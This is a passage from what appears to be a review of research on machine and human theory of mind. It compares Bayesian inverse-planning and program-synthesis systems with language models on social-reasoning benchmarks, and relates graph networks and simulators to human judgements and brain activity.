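| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o did just as well when it applied Bayes' rule itself as when a program did. It improved because the problem was split into separate requests, one for each hypothesis. The weaker models needed the program, and even with exact arithmetic they still did much worse than GPT-4o, presumably because they estimated the likelihoods less accurately.

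The exact calculation is a Bayesian model, so this test suits a Bayesian system. Gelpí and colleagues have no human answers for the task. They argue that LAIP probably matches people because a similar Bayesian model matched people on a similar task in 2011, which is indirect evidence.

### Mary and the cabinet

They also used MMToM-QA, a set of video and text questions about people looking for things in a flat. In one question, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it without taking them, and the system has to choose which of two things she was trying to get. If she had wanted the chips, she would probably have taken them.

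On the questions about goals, people chose the expected answer 74% of the time. GPT-4 scored 34%, which is worse than guessing, while LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%. An earlier inverse planning system, BIP-ALM, scored 61.7%. When the person's belief had just been updated, GPT-4 scored only 2.7%, which suggests that it was consistently following a wrong rule. LAIP scored 80% on those questions, above the 65% for people. But when the person had a false belief, LAIP scored only 47%, compared with 68% for BIP-ALM and 77% for people.

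### Letting the system choose the model

LAIP assumes that the hypotheses are about preferences, but questions about beliefs and questions about what one person thinks another wants each need a different model. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a system that also chooses which hidden variables to include and how far back in the story to look.

In one of their stories, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses and plans to use them in an anniversary bouquet. A monkey sneaks in and damages the roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged.

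AutoToM begins with the smallest model that could answer the question. Here it contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. GPT-4o proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates each conditional probability, such as how likely Kavya would be to see the damage. This model gives a 50% chance that she believes the roses are fresh, because nothing in it says whether she noticed. AutoToM then calculates the model's utility:

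U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has probability 1. For two equally likely answers, H is 0.693. With two hidden variables, Kavya's observation and her belief, the utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. The threshold for accepting a model is −0.693, so AutoToM rejects this one.

AutoToM then tries adding variables. When it includes Kavya's goal and action, her use of the roses becomes evidence that she believes they are fresh, because a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly pick damaged flowers. The probability that she holds this belief rises to 97%. The entropy falls to 0.135 and the utility rises to −0.195, which is above the threshold. If no variable had helped enough, AutoToM would have added an earlier moment from the story and tried again.

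A model's utility rises with its confidence, even when its answer is wrong. For a question with two answers and a model with two hidden variables, a probability of about 64% is enough to pass the threshold. The search is therefore only as good as the estimates from GPT-4o.

### Five tests and three reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on MMToM-QA and four other sets of questions. ToMi and BigToM are based on short stories, many of them about false beliefs. Hi-ToM's questions cover beliefs up to the fourth order. MuMA-ToM's questions are about two people shown in video and text. They cover what each person believes or wants, and what one thinks the other is trying to do. For example, one question is whether Jessica is more likely to be helping or hindering Kevin if she knows what he wants.

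The researchers compared AutoToM with GPT-4o, which it uses for its estimates, and with three reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
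| o3-mini, high effort | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

AutoToM has the best average by eight points, but most of that lead comes from MMToM-QA. On the other four tests, AutoToM averages 82.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averages 79.2%. At least one reasoning model does better than AutoToM on three of those four, and AutoToM ties with o3-mini on BigToM.

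On MMToM-QA, AutoToM's lead over the three reasoning models is largest on questions about goals, where it scored 69% and they all scored below 50%. People get about three-quarters of these questions right, so the reasoning models' low scores seem to come mostly from their own errors and not from an odd answer key. AutoToM's clearest advantage in accuracy is therefore in inferring what someone wants from a long record of movements, the problem inverse planning was designed for.

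Searching for a model structure also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the structure to include beliefs and goals but not beliefs about another person's mind, the average score fell to 72.6%, and the score on MuMA-ToM fell from 81% to 51%. Earlier systems with fixed structures generalized even less well. LIMP, which was designed for scenes with more than one person, scored 77% on MuMA-ToM but 6.5% on Hi-ToM.

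### Agreement with graded judgements

A system can choose the right answer and still be much more or less certain than people are. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues described in words the animations from Baker and colleagues' maze and food-truck experiments, then compared each system's probabilities with the original human ratings. The table gives the correlations.

| Judgement | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | AutoToM |
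|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the maze | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Desire for each food truck | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Belief about the hidden truck | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The reasoning models came slightly closer to people than AutoToM did in the maze, where the agent can see everything. AutoToM was clearly closer with the food trucks, where the student sees only part of the scene. Its figures are near those of the hand-written model in the original study, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, although the wording of the captions may have made the task easier or harder than watching the animations.

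AutoToM's probabilities were also useful for choosing actions. In a simulated household, a helper watched someone set a table or put away groceries, guessed the goal and tried to help them finish faster. AutoToM's guesses gave an average speedup of 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o's guesses and 6.3% for a goal picked at random. All three helpers used the same planning program, so the difference comes from the quality of the guesses. This is one of the few results in this line of work that concern functional theory of mind. The test covered 20 episodes and four kinds of chore, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they took more than a minute per step.

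### A planner instead of a guess

In LAIP and AutoToM, the language model estimates how likely an action would be under each hypothesis. In LIRAS, the system from *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, the language model instead writes code that lets a planner calculate this likelihood.

Given the written instructions for an experiment, a language model writes a small program in a standard planning language. The program lists the types of object, the possible actions, what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. It might state that a player can open a door only with a key of the same colour. The language model also describes the agent, including its possible goals, what it can see and what each action might cost. A version of the model that handles images reads each frame of the animation one grid square at a time and records what is there. LIRAS then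 does ordinary inverse planning, using a planner that finds the shortest route to each possible goal.

The tests included the food trucks and an experiment about an astronaut who crosses different terrains and may stop to pick up packages. People judged how hard each terrain was to walk on and how much the astronaut wanted each package. The other tests were puzzles in which a player collects keys to reach one of four gems. In some puzzles, the instructions changed the rules but the pictures stayed the same. All the figures are correlations with average human judgements.

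| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 | LIRAS, language model infers | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| One key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Two keys open one door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
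| Keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Key and door differ in colour | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Two players cooperate | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model, for all its reading and writing. The fourth column shows how Gemini did when it was given the same code and descriptions but had to judge the answer itself. On most of the tasks it did hardly better than without them, so a correct description of the scene was not enough for a model of that size. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that the inference step matters.

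The comparison with o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, is closer. LIRAS averages 0.77 over the nine rows and o3 averages 0.63. LIRAS is far ahead on the food trucks, the astronaut's rewards and the puzzle with reusable keys, but o3 is slightly ahead on three tasks, and they are level on the two-key puzzle.

In one of the puzzles with keys and doors, a player walks up a few steps and turns right. When each key opens only one door, people think the player is heading for gem B, because someone who wanted gem A would have gone for the nearer keys on the left. When keys are reusable, a single key on the right opens both doors on the way to A, so people think A and B are about equally likely. LIRAS's judgments changed in the same way, but the other models, including o3, still rated B much more likely.

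LIRAS reads only grids, and someone has to specify which actions are possible and, for instance, that people cannot walk through buildings. It can handle two players who cooperate, but its developers say it cannot yet handle competition properly.

### Strength, effort and energy drinks

The model synthesis architecture that Tenenbaum describes in his essay is the most general of these systems, because the language model writes the entire probabilistic program. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested a prototype on stories about team sports. A typical story gives the results of several canoe races, followed by questions about how strong Sam is, how hard Sam tried in the first race, and who would win the next one.

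The prototype uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B in four stages. At the first three, it produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the best:

1. It translates each result and each question into code. "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" becomes a condition that the finished program has to satisfy.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in plain English, for example that strength varies a lot between athletes and that stronger athletes may try harder.
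3. Along with this background, it lists which variables depend on which.
4. It turns all of this into a probabilistic program and keeps the first version that runs.

The program then simulates many tournaments, each with its own random strengths and efforts, and discards those whose results differ from the story's. It uses the remaining tournaments to answer questions. For example, if Sam is strong in most of them, Sam is probably strong.

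In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport works. In the second, 80 people read shorter versions and had to fill in the gaps. In the third, Wong and colleagues asked 20 people to make up facts that would change their own predictions, such as an athlete taking an energy drink or straining a shoulder muscle, then gave these facts to 20 others. No model written in advance could have had variables for all of these facts. The prototype added the variables, in one case making an athlete pull 1.3 times as hard after an energy drink.

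In all three experiments, the prototype's answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The prototype's answers were also closer to people's than Llama's own, whether Llama answered directly or step by step, and the advantage was largest in the experiment with made-up facts. The exception was the biathlon, the least familiar sport, where Llama alone did about as well as the prototype.

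Llama on its own often overreacted to surprises. Suppose Sam is either the better paddler, and beats Kay 80% of the time, or the worse one, and beats Kay 20% of the time. After three wins, Sam is 98% likely to be the better paddler, and after a loss in the fourth race, still 94% likely. In some stories, a single loss like this led Llama to rate the two athletes equal or reverse their order, which neither people nor the prototype did.

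However, the prototype's prompts included example programs for the other two sports, and all three sports have the same basic structure, with one trait that lasts and another that changes from match to match. Wong and colleagues found that the prototype's programs often stayed too close to these examples. It had trouble with injuries that affected only later matches until the researchers gave it a way to represent the order of events. So people still wrote part of the model, although much less than in earlier work.

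### Right arithmetic with wrong inputs

Bayes' rule cannot correct a bad hypothesis or a bad likelihood. In one of AutoToM's stories, a chef called Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup, an apprentice swaps it for tomato paste, and Kofi carries on cooking. AutoToM answered that Kofi believed the soup contained tomato paste, because the language model had wrongly proposed that he saw the swap. AutoToM gave the right answer after a user pointed out that nothing in the story shows he saw it, and that his goal was to make a soup with peanut butter. Users can find such mistakes because AutoToM lists its assumptions, but only if they check them.

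The true explanation may also be missing from the list. The calculation then divides the probability among the listed explanations, and the best of them can look convincing. LAIP partly guards against this by including the hypothesis that the colleague likes "something completely unexpected", which ended up with 6% of the probability. Gelpí and colleagues add that a language model may propose stereotyped explanations, which the calculation would then make look more rigorous than they are.

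Generated code can be wrong in subtler ways. The sports prototype sometimes wrote in its notes that a canoe team's speed was the average of its members' speeds, then produced a program that did not calculate an average. Both this prototype and LIRAS check that a program runs, but that check does not catch a wrong rule. The figure of 1.3 for the effect of an energy drink is also the language model's guess rather than a measurement, and the fit can look good as long as that guess resembles the participants' guesses.

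These systems can also misread a scene. The developers of LIRAS tried to include AutoToM in their comparison by having a language model describe the key puzzles in words. For the puzzle in which the player walks up and turns right, the model wrote in one description that the player moved down one square and then up one. They gave up on the comparison because careful inference could not have corrected such errors.

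### What the answers cost

AutoToM sends GPT-4o an average of 27 requests and uses about 10,000 tokens per question. BigToM questions need 14 requests and Hi-ToM questions need 36. If AutoToM always considered the whole story, it would average 47 requests overall and 101 on MMToM-QA. LAIP makes a separate request for every hypothesis at every step, so 20 hypotheses and a path of four moves take 80 requests. LIRAS has to read every square of a grid, or 100 squares for a 10 × 10 grid.

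These requests make the comparison with a single direct answer somewhat unfair, because the combined systems use far more computation. LAIP's results with GPT-4o show that some of the gain comes from the extra computation alone. Reasoning models are a better comparison because they also use a lot of computation for each answer, and they can be slower than AutoToM.

The sports prototype takes a lot of computation for a different reason. The program must discard every simulated tournament that conflicts with a result in the story, and more of them conflict when the story includes more results. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in their third experiment partly because of the time this took.

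### Stronger language models

The advantage of the combined systems over plain language models depends heavily on the choice of language model. It is very large for Gemini 2.0 Flash, smaller for reasoning models and, on several tests of accuracy, absent. Wong and colleagues did not test a reasoning model, but they expect leading ones to do better than Llama on their stories.

None of the four studies includes a model newer than o3, and language models have improved a great deal since, so AutoToM may no longer lead in accuracy. The lead in matching graded judgements may have lasted longer, because a model can learn to pick right answers without learning how unsure people are, but this is a guess until someone repeats the tests.

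A better language model should also improve the combined systems, by proposing better hypotheses and writing better programs. Wong and colleagues say both effects are likely and only a direct test would show which is larger. In LAIP, moving from LLaMA 3-8B to GPT-4o raised the correlation with the exact calculation from 0.55 to 0.94, but it also made the separate arithmetic unnecessary. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the probabilistic part may still be useful for checking a system's assumptions after it stops improving the answers.

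### The missing relationships

These systems combine deep learning with probabilistic inference. How relational their representations are depends on what counts as a relation. LIRAS writes code with relations such as "has" and "adjacent to", and the sports programs have rules that apply to any athlete and any pair of teams. Both are relational by Battaglia et al.'s definition, in which rules act on entities and the relations between them. The language models in all four systems also use attention to pass messages between every pair of words.

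But none of the four has a variable for the relationship between people. AutoToM can represent only what someone observes, believes and wants, including beliefs about another person's mind. When asked whether Jessica is helping or hindering Kevin, it treats helping as one of Jessica's possible goals. It cannot represent that they are old friends, so it cannot use their friendship to interpret what she does next. The people in the sports stories are teammates for a race or two, and the programs only add up or average their efforts.

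The 2026 model of intimacy comes closer to the full combination because it has a variable for the relationship, but its designers wrote the formula for discomfort by hand, and it applies to one kind of social judgement. In principle, a system like the sports prototype could write such a formula itself, since its programming language can express almost any probabilistic model. To test this, researchers could give it stories like the one about the burrito, without examples that mention closeness or discomfort, and check whether its programs include variables for both.

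## Does human social perception rely on relations, on inference about minds, or on both?

None of those systems has a variable for friendship, yet people often seem to see at a glance whether two others are friends. There are two main accounts of how they do it. In one, observers first work out what each person wants and then infer the relationship from that, as in inverse planning. In the other, the visual system recognises the relationship directly from positions, movements and contact, much as it recognises a face.

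Malik and Isik review evidence for the visual account. When each eye sees a different picture and the two compete for awareness, social interactions have an advantage. People also find interacting pairs more easily in visual search, quickly see who is acting on whom, and have trouble with interacting pairs shown upside down, as they do with faces. These findings suggest that the visual system processes interactions in a special way, but they don't show that it can tell friends from enemies. Earlier visual models did that badly, which counted in favour of inverse planning. Malik and Isik therefore built a better visual model and compared it with an inverse planning model on the same scenes.

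### The PHASE videos

The scenes came from *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two agents with eyes move around a flat room that contains walls, four coloured landmarks and two objects they can push or carry. Each agent has either a physical goal, such as taking the pink object to the yellow landmark, or a social one, such as helping the other agent. A planning program chooses the agents' actions, and a physics engine simulates the results. The agents see only part of the room and differ in size and strength, so one may be too big for a gap or too weak to move an object.

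The agents' behaviour looks plausible to viewers. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three people steer the agents by keyboard, then asked viewers how likely humans were to behave as each video showed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the videos made by people scored 4.06 and the simulated ones 3.98.

Malik and Isik used 400 of the animations as a standard set and the other 100, which had new room layouts and goals, as a generalisation set. Of their 308 raters, 241 judged standard animations and 67 judged generalisation animations, and every animation received at least ten ratings. The raters chose between "friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial", and were not told that the agents had particular goals.

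Viewers often saw friendship or hostility in videos where the agents had neutral goals. For example, two agents who both had the goal of taking the blue ball to the green landmark could look like partners. Malik and Isik therefore scored the models against the most common human answer instead of the simulator's label.

### A network that sees who touches what

SocialGNN turns each frame of a video into a graph. The nodes are the two agents and two objects, and each node has a position, velocity, angle, size and a label for agent or object. An edge joins two entities when they touch. If the red and green agents are both holding the blue object, there are edges from red to blue and from green to blue, but none between red and green.

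SocialGNN applies the same learned function to every edge, combining information about the two entities that the edge joins with the positions of the walls and landmarks. A network with memory then accumulates this information frame by frame, and a simple classifier labels the relationship after the last frame. The model does not predict where anyone will go next.

Malik and Isik tested whether the graph matters by building VisualRNN, a matched network without one. It receives the same properties of the same entities in one long list. A second version, VisualRNN-Rel, also receives a list of which entities are touching, so it has the same information as SocialGNN but does not organise it by pairs.

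### A simulator that tests explanations

The inverse planning model, SIMPLE, starts from a hypothesis about what each agent wants, whether either one is trying to help or hinder the other, and how strong they are. It runs a simulation of the scene under that hypothesis and compares the result with the video. The closer the simulated paths are to the real ones, the more probable the hypothesis:

P(video | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed states)

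Suppose the green agent follows the red one to an object, and SIMPLE compares two hypotheses, that green is helping and that green wants the object for itself. In this made-up case, the simulation of helping differs from the video by a total of 30 units and the other simulation by 70. With β = 0.05, the value Ying and colleagues use, the video is exp(0.05 × 40) ≈ 7.4 times as probable if green is helping. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, helping is now 88% likely.

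SIMPLE cannot try every explanation. Each agent has 36 possible goals, so there are 1,296 pairs of goals even before strength and helpfulness are considered. Ying and colleagues' version begins with 15 quick guesses based only on the movements. For example, an agent that has been getting closer to a landmark probably wants to go there. SIMPLE simulates all 15 guesses, looks for a stretch of the video that a simulation doesn't match, and uses that stretch to propose a better hypothesis. It does this six times. The simulated agents also explore 1,000 possible futures each time they choose a movement, so the method is slow.

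### What each model got right

Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on 300 standard videos and tested it on the other 100, repeating this with ten different splits. SocialGNN predicted the most common human answer almost as often as individual raters gave that answer. It did significantly better than VisualRNN and also beat SIMPLE. The extra list of contacts did not help VisualRNN-Rel.

SocialGNN performed worse when the researchers removed the edges between agents and objects, even though they kept the edges between agents. What two agents do with an object is often the best clue to their relationship.

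SIMPLE did better than SocialGNN on the generalisation set, though SocialGNN was still close to average human agreement. SIMPLE needed thousands of times as much computing time and memory.

SocialGNN and SIMPLE each had an advantage. SocialGNN learned from human judgements of similar videos, which SIMPLE never saw. SIMPLE contains a planner and a physics engine like those that produced the videos, so its assumptions about how the agents behave are close to the truth. No comparable simulator exists for real social scenes such as parties. The comparison between SocialGNN and VisualRNN is fairer, but it used small networks and only 300 training examples. With far more data, a plain network might learn on its own to organise the scene by pairs, as Li and Webb's networks did with abstract rules.

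### Different parts of the same judgements

Malik and Isik also used representational similarity analysis, which measures whether pairs of videos that are similar for one system are also similar for another. Suppose 80% of raters call video A friendly and 20% call it adversarial. Video B gets 70% friendly, 10% neutral and 20% adversarial, and video C gets 10% neutral and 90% adversarial. One measure of the distance between two videos is one minus the correlation between their lists of percentages, which is almost 0 for A and B and about 1.4 for A and C. A model's numbers for each video give a second set of distances, and the analysis correlates the two sets. With 100 videos, there are 4,950 pairs.

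| Correlation with human distances | Standard set | Generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SIMPLE | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SocialGNN, controlling for SIMPLE | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| SIMPLE, controlling for SocialGNN | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The last two rows show how well each model's distances correlate with people's after the researchers removed whatever the other model's distances could predict. Each model still explained some of the variation in human distances on both sets. Squaring each correlation gives the share that only that model explains. On the generalisation set, this is about 12% for SocialGNN and 11% for SIMPLE. Both models explain another 15% or so, and neither explains the remaining 60% or more, part of which is noise in the ratings.

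Malik and Isik conclude that people combine perceptual and mentalistic strategies, which is a natural reading of the result but not the only one. Two imperfect models that make different mistakes will usually each explain something the other misses, even if people use a single method that neither model captures. The result does count against the idea that SocialGNN is just a faster version of SIMPLE, since the two would then make similar mistakes.

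### Asking about goals as well

Ying and colleagues, whose team includes the creators of PHASE, repeated the comparison with harder questions. They showed 100 of the videos to 200 participants, who chose each agent's most likely goal from a list and then judged the relationship. This time the pair of goals determined the correct relationship. Agents who share a goal count as friendly, and agents who want to take the same object to different places count as adversarial. By this rule, 200 of the 500 videos are friendly, 192 adversarial and 108 neutral, close to the 198, 190 and 112 that viewers judged in 2023.

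The researchers extended SocialGNN to predict goals by adding the landmarks as nodes. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that can process video, and a version of inverse planning without physics. This version represented, for example, when an agent was touching an object but not whether the agent was strong enough to move it.

SIMPLE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers about goals and 0.78 with their answers about relationships. All the other models had correlations below 0.6. The correlations between the answers of two halves of the participants were higher, at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships, so SIMPLE does not fully capture people's judgments, especially about relationships.

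The models differed most on scenes of competition. Two agents may hold the same object and pull it towards different landmarks, as in a tug-of-war. Because both are touching the object, SocialGNN's edges are the same as if the agents were carrying it together, and only the details of the movement show that they disagree. SocialGNN classified none of these relationships correctly and often mistook the rivals for partners. SIMPLE got 91% of them right, because a simulation of two agents with a shared goal does not produce such jerky movement. The uncertainty around that figure runs from 72% to 100%, so there were probably few such videos.

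SIMPLE was less accurate at identifying the competitors' goals, getting 59% right compared with 76% for people. In one video, the red and green agents both want the blue circle, and green eventually steals it from red. SIMPLE identified red's goal but inferred that green was mainly trying to get in red's way.

The version without physics was good at recognising when two agents were acting independently, but identified only 35% of their goals in those scenes. Recognising the broad type of relationship may therefore take much less computation than working out exactly what each person wants. This would help explain why SocialGNN did so well in 2023, when raters chose between only three relationships.

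The second comparison between SocialGNN and SIMPLE is not neutral either. Participants who have to pick each agent's goal from a list will probably think harder about goals than people who are only watching. SocialGNN had to learn 36 goals for each agent from a few hundred videos, while SIMPLE had them from the start. Ying and colleagues also accept that SIMPLE is probably too slow to be a model of how people perceive such scenes in real time.

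### Looking for both models in the brain

In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Isik and three colleagues, including one of SIMPLE's designers, then compared the models with brain activity. They preregistered the prediction that the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), a region that responds when people see others interact, would resemble SocialGNN. They also predicted that the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), which responds when people think about someone's beliefs, would resemble SIMPLE. On this account, vision would supply a rough description of the interaction, and the TPJ would work out the motives.

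The researchers analysed data from 25 people, who watched 50 ten-second clips from the generalisation set in a brain scanner, usually five times each. They located the two regions separately in each person. To find the pSTS, they used films in which moving dots trace the outlines of people who either interact or act alone. To find the TPJ, they compared activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs, a control much like Debbie Zaitchik's for the Sally-Anne test. They then calculated how different the activity patterns were for each pair of clips and compared these differences with the models'.

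The prediction was wrong. Both models matched the pattern of activity in both regions on the right side of the brain, with no significant difference between them. Each model also explained something the other did not, in both regions. These results held after the researchers removed the small area where the regions overlap, and the models still matched the activity after controlling for simple motion in the videos. ControlRNN, the matched network without a graph, explained activity in a motion-sensitive visual area but not in the pSTS or the TPJ. Because it had the same input as SocialGNN, this suggests that organising the scene by relations is important for matching these regions.

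The choice of clips made it easier to find separate contributions. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 50 clips and chose one on which the two models correlated weakly with each other (0.27) but fairly well with people (0.50 and 0.46). This is a sensible way to tell two models apart, but the size of their separate contributions may not be typical of social scenes, or even of PHASE.

A more serious problem is that SIMPLE's conclusions matched the brain better than a measure closer to its internal workings did. The researchers represented each clip by SIMPLE's final probabilities for "friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial". When they instead used the distances between simulated and observed paths, the match was significantly worse in both regions. They think these distances were probably a poor way to represent the model. They may be right, but the evidence that the brain simulates paths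 is still weaker than the evidence that it reaches the same conclusions as SIMPLE.

### Relations first, inference later

An exploratory analysis divided each clip into five two-second periods. In the pSTS, SocialGNN's separate contribution rose in the early periods and then fell, whereas SIMPLE's grew steadily towards the end. This difference in timing was significant (p < 0.001). The TPJ showed a similar but non-significant pattern (p = 0.062).

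The researchers suggest that the brain may process relations first and then make inferences about minds, with both stages visible in both regions. This fits an older idea in psychology that people have fast, automatic processes and slower, more flexible ones. It would also explain why the two kinds of processing could not be separated by region.

There are other explanations. SIMPLE's probabilities describe its judgement after the whole clip, when viewers also know more, so brain activity late in the clip might resemble them however the brain reached its conclusion. Brain scans of this kind also measure slow changes in blood flow, so if the TPJ did all the inference and quickly sent the result back to the pSTS, both regions would appear to do it. Faster recordings from inside the brain could test this.

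### Real people on video

SocialGNN can also handle videos of real people, as long as someone defines the edges. Malik and Isik used 299 YouTube videos in which annotators had marked the people, the objects and the direction of each person's gaze. An edge ran from each person to whatever they were looking at. SocialGNN was better than VisualRNN at recognising whether people were communicating through gaze and how, for example by looking at each other or following someone else's gaze. A standard image-recognition network did no better than chance on the simpler of these questions. SocialGNN still performed far worse than humans, and SIMPLE could not be tested because it needs a simulator of the scene.

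A larger comparison found that this weakness is common among vision networks. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 silent three-second videos of people in everyday situations. Human raters had scored each video on features such as how large the scene was, how close together the people were, whether they were communicating and how pleasant the scene was. The study tested 348 image networks, 8 video networks and a smaller group of language models, which read captions that people had written for the videos. For each network, the researchers used 200 videos to fit a simple statistical model that predicted the ratings from the network's internal activity, then tested its predictions on the other 50.

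Many vision networks predicted the size of the scene about as well as the agreement between raters allowed, but they did much worse on social questions. The networks' size, design and training made no notable difference. On every social or action rating, the best model was a language model given only the captions.

This could mean that social judgements depend on something beyond vision. Garcia and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because people make many of these judgements quickly and because the ratings also predict activity in visual areas of the brain, which the language models could not explain. Video networks predicted brain activity better, but no type of model predicted both the ratings and brain activity well. The language models may also have benefited from the caption instructions, which asked for "actions and interactions". Shuffling the words in the captions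 hardly affected most predictions, so the language models' advantage came mostly from words like "talking" and much less from information about who was talking to whom.

Most of these networks had learned to label pictures or match them with text, and they did not include the newest large language models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well today's models could answer questions about the people in a video.

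### Twelve numbers

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, investigated what the vision networks were missing. They used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body, which gave 270 numbers for two people. They predicted the ratings of the same videos from these numbers alone and compared the results with those of more than 350 vision networks.

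| Rating | Networks that body points beat | Average gain from adding 12 numbers to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 93% | 0.06 |
| Distance between the people | 74% | 0.08 |
| Whether they face each other | 99% | 0.29 |
| Whether they are communicating | 76% | 0.15 |
| Whether they are acting together | 98% | 0.08 |

The gains are increases in the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The 12 numbers give each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions. They predicted the ratings almost as well as all 270, with an average difference in correlation of 0.03. Without depth, the correlation fell by an average of 0.29. In a flat image, two people may seem side by side when one is several metres behind the other.

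Networks whose internal activity contained more of this three-dimensional information also matched people's social ratings more closely. This correlation across networks was 0.66 for whether people face each other and zero for scene size. Qin and Isik conclude that simple, explicit information about bodies in space supports much of human social perception.

The study's evidence is strongest for whether people face each other, the only rating where the body points' lead over the average vision network was statistically significant. That judgement is close to a description of posture, so it is unsurprising that posture predicts it. The researchers also averaged each person's posture over the three seconds, which removes gestures and turn-taking, and they acknowledge that motives and intentions probably require more than these features. The study therefore supports the visual account for judging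 whether two people are interacting, but it does not test whether an observer can tell a friendly argument from a hostile one without thinking about what the people want.

Qin, Malik and Isik (2025) found in *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes* that small networks trained on relational cues such as gaze predicted people's judgements better than far larger vision networks. The small networks also explained more of the activity in the superior temporal sulcus. The researchers say that later work should separate the effects of relational and non-relational cues.

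Large networks can also acquire some of what they lack through training. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) describes a video network that explained 4% of the variation in people's judgements of how similar social videos were. After further training on human similarity judgements, it explained 16%, out of a maximum of about 21% set by how consistent people's judgements are. So a general-purpose network can move much closer to people without a hand-made graph, though this one needed human judgements to do so, much as SocialGNN did.

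### Who did what to whom

People also learn about social events through sentences. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but describe different events. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested whether the brain and language models distinguish such sentences to the same degree. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a powerful brain scanner. The sentences were grouped into six families, within which the researchers added words, replaced them or swapped the roles of the people and things.

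The researchers then compared the patterns of brain activity with four ways of representing a sentence:

- an average of its words, which ignores their order
- the internal numbers of transformers
- a graph of the sentence's meaning
- a hybrid, in which GPT-4 labels each word's role and the model stores a separate list of numbers for each role

A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table shows correlations for pairs from the same family, where the shared words make it hard to rely on vocabulary.

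| Representation | Brain activity in language regions | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with labelled roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The word-averaging models and the transformers represented sentences with swapped roles as more alike than the brain did. Only the two models with explicit roles had positive correlations, although these were tiny. The models differed much less across all pairs of sentences, including those from different families.

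Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found something similar in four older language models. The models' overall representation of "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to the version with the roles reversed than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same thing. Some of their attention heads captured the roles reliably, which fits with McCoy and colleagues' finding that language models store words together with their roles. The models can use this information, but in these four it only weakly influenced the representation of the whole sentence.

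A weak influence does not mean poor understanding, either. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 how similar the sentences were, its answers had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, a closer match than any of the four representations gave. They stress that their results do not show that transformers lack information about roles. The brain data are also hard to interpret, because people's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity for these pairs. It is therefore unclear what a correlation of 0.070 means for how the brain represents meaning. The study gives modest support to the idea that relations matter to the brain, in language as well as vision, but it provides no evidence about inferring goals.

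### What a good match can show

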